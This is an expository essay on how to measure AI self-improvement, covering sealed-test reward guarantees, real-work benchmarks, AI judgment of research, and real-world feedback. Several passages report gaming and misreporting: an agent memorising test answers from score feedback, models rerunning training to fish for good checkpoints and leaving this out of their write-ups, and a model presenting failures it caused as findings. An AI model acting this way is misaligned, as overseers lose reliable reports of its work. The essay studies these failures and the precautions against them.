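Mittal and Gupta cap the loss at about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models and 512 questions, there is a 95% probability that measured progress exceeds true progress by at most 0.94. With a million possible models, this limit rises only to 1.20. But *N* counts every model the agent could become, not just those it tries. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so by this formula the test would need about 12 trillion questions to bring Δ down to 0.1. Other ways of measuring a network's flexibility can give better bounds, but Mittal and Gupta accept that the bound guarantees nothing if the model can memorise the test.

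### How the guarantee fails

The proof holds only if the agent's reward falls when its loss rises. If the designer clips the reward so that only improvements count, the agent can earn reward by repeatedly damaging and repairing its model, as it can under simple compression progress. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, clipped rewards totalled 1.42 while the model's loss on the sealed test ended slightly higher than it began.

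The cancellation also fails if the agent is scored on data it chooses itself. It might improve on a page of French in one round and on a list of chess moves in the next, while forgetting the French. The rewards then come from different tests, so they don't cancel. In the experiments, progress was between 29 and 30 on self-chosen data but between 0.72 and 0.74 on the sealed test, an overstatement by a factor of about 40. When the researchers biased the choice of data more strongly, performance on the sealed test got slightly worse.

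Memorising the test does the most direct damage. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model on the test itself, which had only 24 examples, apparent progress was +2.39, but true progress, measured on fresh examples, was −1.50.

An agent can even memorise the answers to a test that it never sees, if it learns its score often enough. On a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, an agent that guesses at random gets about 100 right. If it then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score, it will have every answer right after trying 200 changes.

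Mittal and Gupta simulated an attack of this kind with 8,000 attempts on a test of 200 examples. The progress it reported exceeded true progress by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. Any of four precautions stopped it:

- scoring each attempt on a fresh random part of the test
- reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far
- rounding the scores
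- giving a single score at the end

A larger test also prevented the attack, which always succeeded with up to 800 examples and never with 3,200 or more. However, most of these precautions withhold information, and a loop that makes many small improvements needs feedback on small changes in its score. The rewriting agent in AIDE² received the kind of feedback that makes this attack possible.

Mittal and Gupta also used progress on the sealed test to decide what a model should train on, choosing from 24 types of learnable puzzle and 8 types of random noise. The model reached a final accuracy of 38.7%. When the reward was prediction error instead, the model spent half its training on noise and reached 33.8%. Choosing at random gave 37.6%, so although the sealed test kept the reward accurate, using it to choose training data was not much better than chance.

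The theorem also applies only to the test the designer chose. As Mittal and Gupta say, it cannot guarantee that the test captures everything that matters to the system's users. If someone sealed the ten benchmarks from the earlier example, the agent would earn its reward honestly by becoming more familiar with tests.

### Comparing scores with real work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

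In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also reports close scores on Epoch AI's capability index, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. The index doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that these two successors were again roughly tied on the index, but that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

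A 17-point gap can matter more than it seems. If a piece of work has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all ten 14% of the time, while a model that meets each one 65% of the time will meet all ten about 1% of the time. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

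The comparison is good evidence that a capability index can miss large differences between leading models. It is much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, because the tasks were few and came from one research organisation. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the scores do not estimate how much of the organisation's work AI could take over.

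Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, though they found it poor at software engineering. They chose 11 fields, including chip design and finance, where they expect the most advanced models to be worth the most, and left out government and real estate. A measure of "real work" therefore has to weight different kinds of work, just as universal intelligence weights different environments.

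A stricter test is whether paying clients would accept an AI's work. The Remote Labor Index, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best result was 2.5% when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is a rapid improvement, but it also shows that a model can progress far on benchmarks before clients would accept most of its work.

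### Judging research

For a self-improving AI, the most relevant work is AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not help.

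Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

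Owen and Bye leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. Either way, a self-improvement loop that accepted its researcher's own reports would adopt Fable 5's useless method and build the next version on it.

Open-ended questions are a further problem because their answers have no score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, though these authors knew the subject better than most reviewers would.

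Expert graders are scarce, so a self-improvement loop would need a model that could tell good research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In August, the best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

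With only 92 pairs, these results are imprecise. A random guesser would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and the best of five random guessers would do so about 18% of the time. The August result is therefore weak evidence of any ability, and the score below chance may also be luck. Still, it seems safe to conclude that models that excel at mathematics have not also become good judges of research.

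However, the labels in *TASTE* are experts' opinions of proposals, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. If two equally good experts agree 77% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of one expert's labels. A better test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but this would take far more resources.

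Some researchers have begun to measure results directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Each participant had eight hours and was randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better model went to better programmers, unless the groups were very small. But the result comes from a single task whose outcome is easy to measure with a timer.

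An intelligence explosion would also require gains in research ability to build on one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this as a ratio:

reproduction number = χ × *a* / σ

Gains grow from one cycle to the next only if the ratio *a*χ/σ is above 1. In this ratio, *a* is how much a gain in ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With *a* at 0.4, χ at 0.5 and σ at 0.3, the ratio is 0.67, so each gain leads to a smaller one.

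More computing power would speed up progress in this model without changing the ratio, so a steep rise in benchmark scores is not enough to conclude that AI is accelerating its own development. Burtsev notes that existing evaluations measure parts of the process but do not yet identify the causal effect of better research ability on later progress.

### Where self-improvement loops exist

Most builders of self-improvement loops avoid these difficulties by working on problems with cheap checks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted 55 loops across 22 fields and sorted the fields by how people check practical work in them:

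1. running a program's tests or comparing an answer with a key
2. running a simulation
3. reproducing a published result
4. carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument
5. asking experts to grade the work, with no correct answer to compare it with

Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields at the first three levels. The other two were a loop for robots handling objects and a narrow one for classifying criminal charges. Tan and colleagues had raised their count from 22 to 55 in August 2026, and all 33 additions were at level 1 or 2. Eight fields still had no loop.

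One explanation would be that models are better in fields where results take little effort to check. Tan and colleagues compared ability and checking effort in 17 fields with a measure of ability. Ability had a correlation of 0.64 with the number of loops, but this fell to 0.45 among fields where checking took equal effort, and the remaining correlation could be due to chance. Checking effort had a correlation of −0.67 with the number of loops even among fields where models were equally able. The comparison is rough because it covers only 17 fields and Tan and colleagues assigned the levels themselves. But models know a good deal about economics, law and history, as they do about fields with many loops, and those three subjects have hardly any loops.

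Ability here is measured by scores on knowledge tests, which may overstate it. Tan and colleagues compared such scores with results on practical work in six fields and found that the practical results were 35 to 83 points lower. Only one of the six comparisons tested the same system on both, so part of the gap may come from comparing newer models with older ones.

The survey shows that the evidence for self-improvement comes almost entirely from fields where a computer can mark the answers. Tan and colleagues want to change this, but they too tested their system on programming and science questions with fixed answers. Hardly anyone has tried loops in the other fields, so the survey cannot show that they would fail there.

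### Whether general intelligence needs real-world problems

A much stronger claim is that self-improvement will not reach the other fields at all without contact with the world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems which automated AI research inside a data centre would get better and better at benchmarks without becoming generally superintelligent. The argument has three main steps:

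1. AI systems become good at what they practise. Their abilities are very uneven, and developers often have to build a separate training exercise for each weakness.
2. For most jobs, the material for practice does not exist. The internet holds plenty of writing *about* running a company, but little record of the work itself.
3. A data centre cannot simulate what is missing. Nobody knows which product customers will prefer until the customers choose, so there is nothing for the simulation to copy.

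Reed illustrates the second step with the card game Dominion. A model trained on strategy guides learns to write convincing advice, which is different from learning to win. He makes an exception for programming, since the text of a program is the work itself. But he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

Mathematics is a better exception. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

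A proof checker is a simple program, far less intelligent than the system that finds the proof, yet it rejects clever but mistaken arguments. However, it cannot check whether the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The checker will accept a one-line proof, because every such even number is 1 plus another odd number. People therefore still have to read the definitions, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a checked proof may not explain that.

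An isolated system can therefore go very far in mathematics, and Reed's argument does not apply there. Whether it applies elsewhere depends on how much of the ability gained from checkable problems carries over to other problems. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, but its successor scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. One organisation's tasks cannot settle the question, though, and both models are impressive at tasks that nobody built a special exercise for.

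The best reply to Reed is that a system would not need to practise every job in advance if it could learn new ones quickly. Developers could train it to learn by giving it thousands of unfamiliar games, as ARC-AGI-3 does on a small scale. Reed answers that researchers in a data centre could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems. That goes too far, since unfamiliar games provide some evidence. But whether fast learning in games predicts fast learning in a hospital or a company is a question of predictive validity, and answering it requires evidence from those workplaces.

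Some of that evidence already exists in records. A tester can run a weather model on old measurements and compare its forecasts with what happened next, because the forecasts don't change the weather. Records are far less useful for judging actions that nobody took. For example, there are no sales figures for a product that was never launched, so Reed's third step is hard to complete in such cases.

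The amount of real-world feedback a system needs depends on what the feedback is for. If two versions of a system each succeed at a job about half the time, a tester needs about 200 trials of each to detect a ten-point difference in their success rates with reasonable confidence, and about 20,000 of each to detect a one-point difference. A developer could run 200 trials to find out whether a year of benchmark gains had produced anything useful. But a loop that accepts hundreds of small edits could not run 20,000 trials for each one if every trial meant managing a company for a year.
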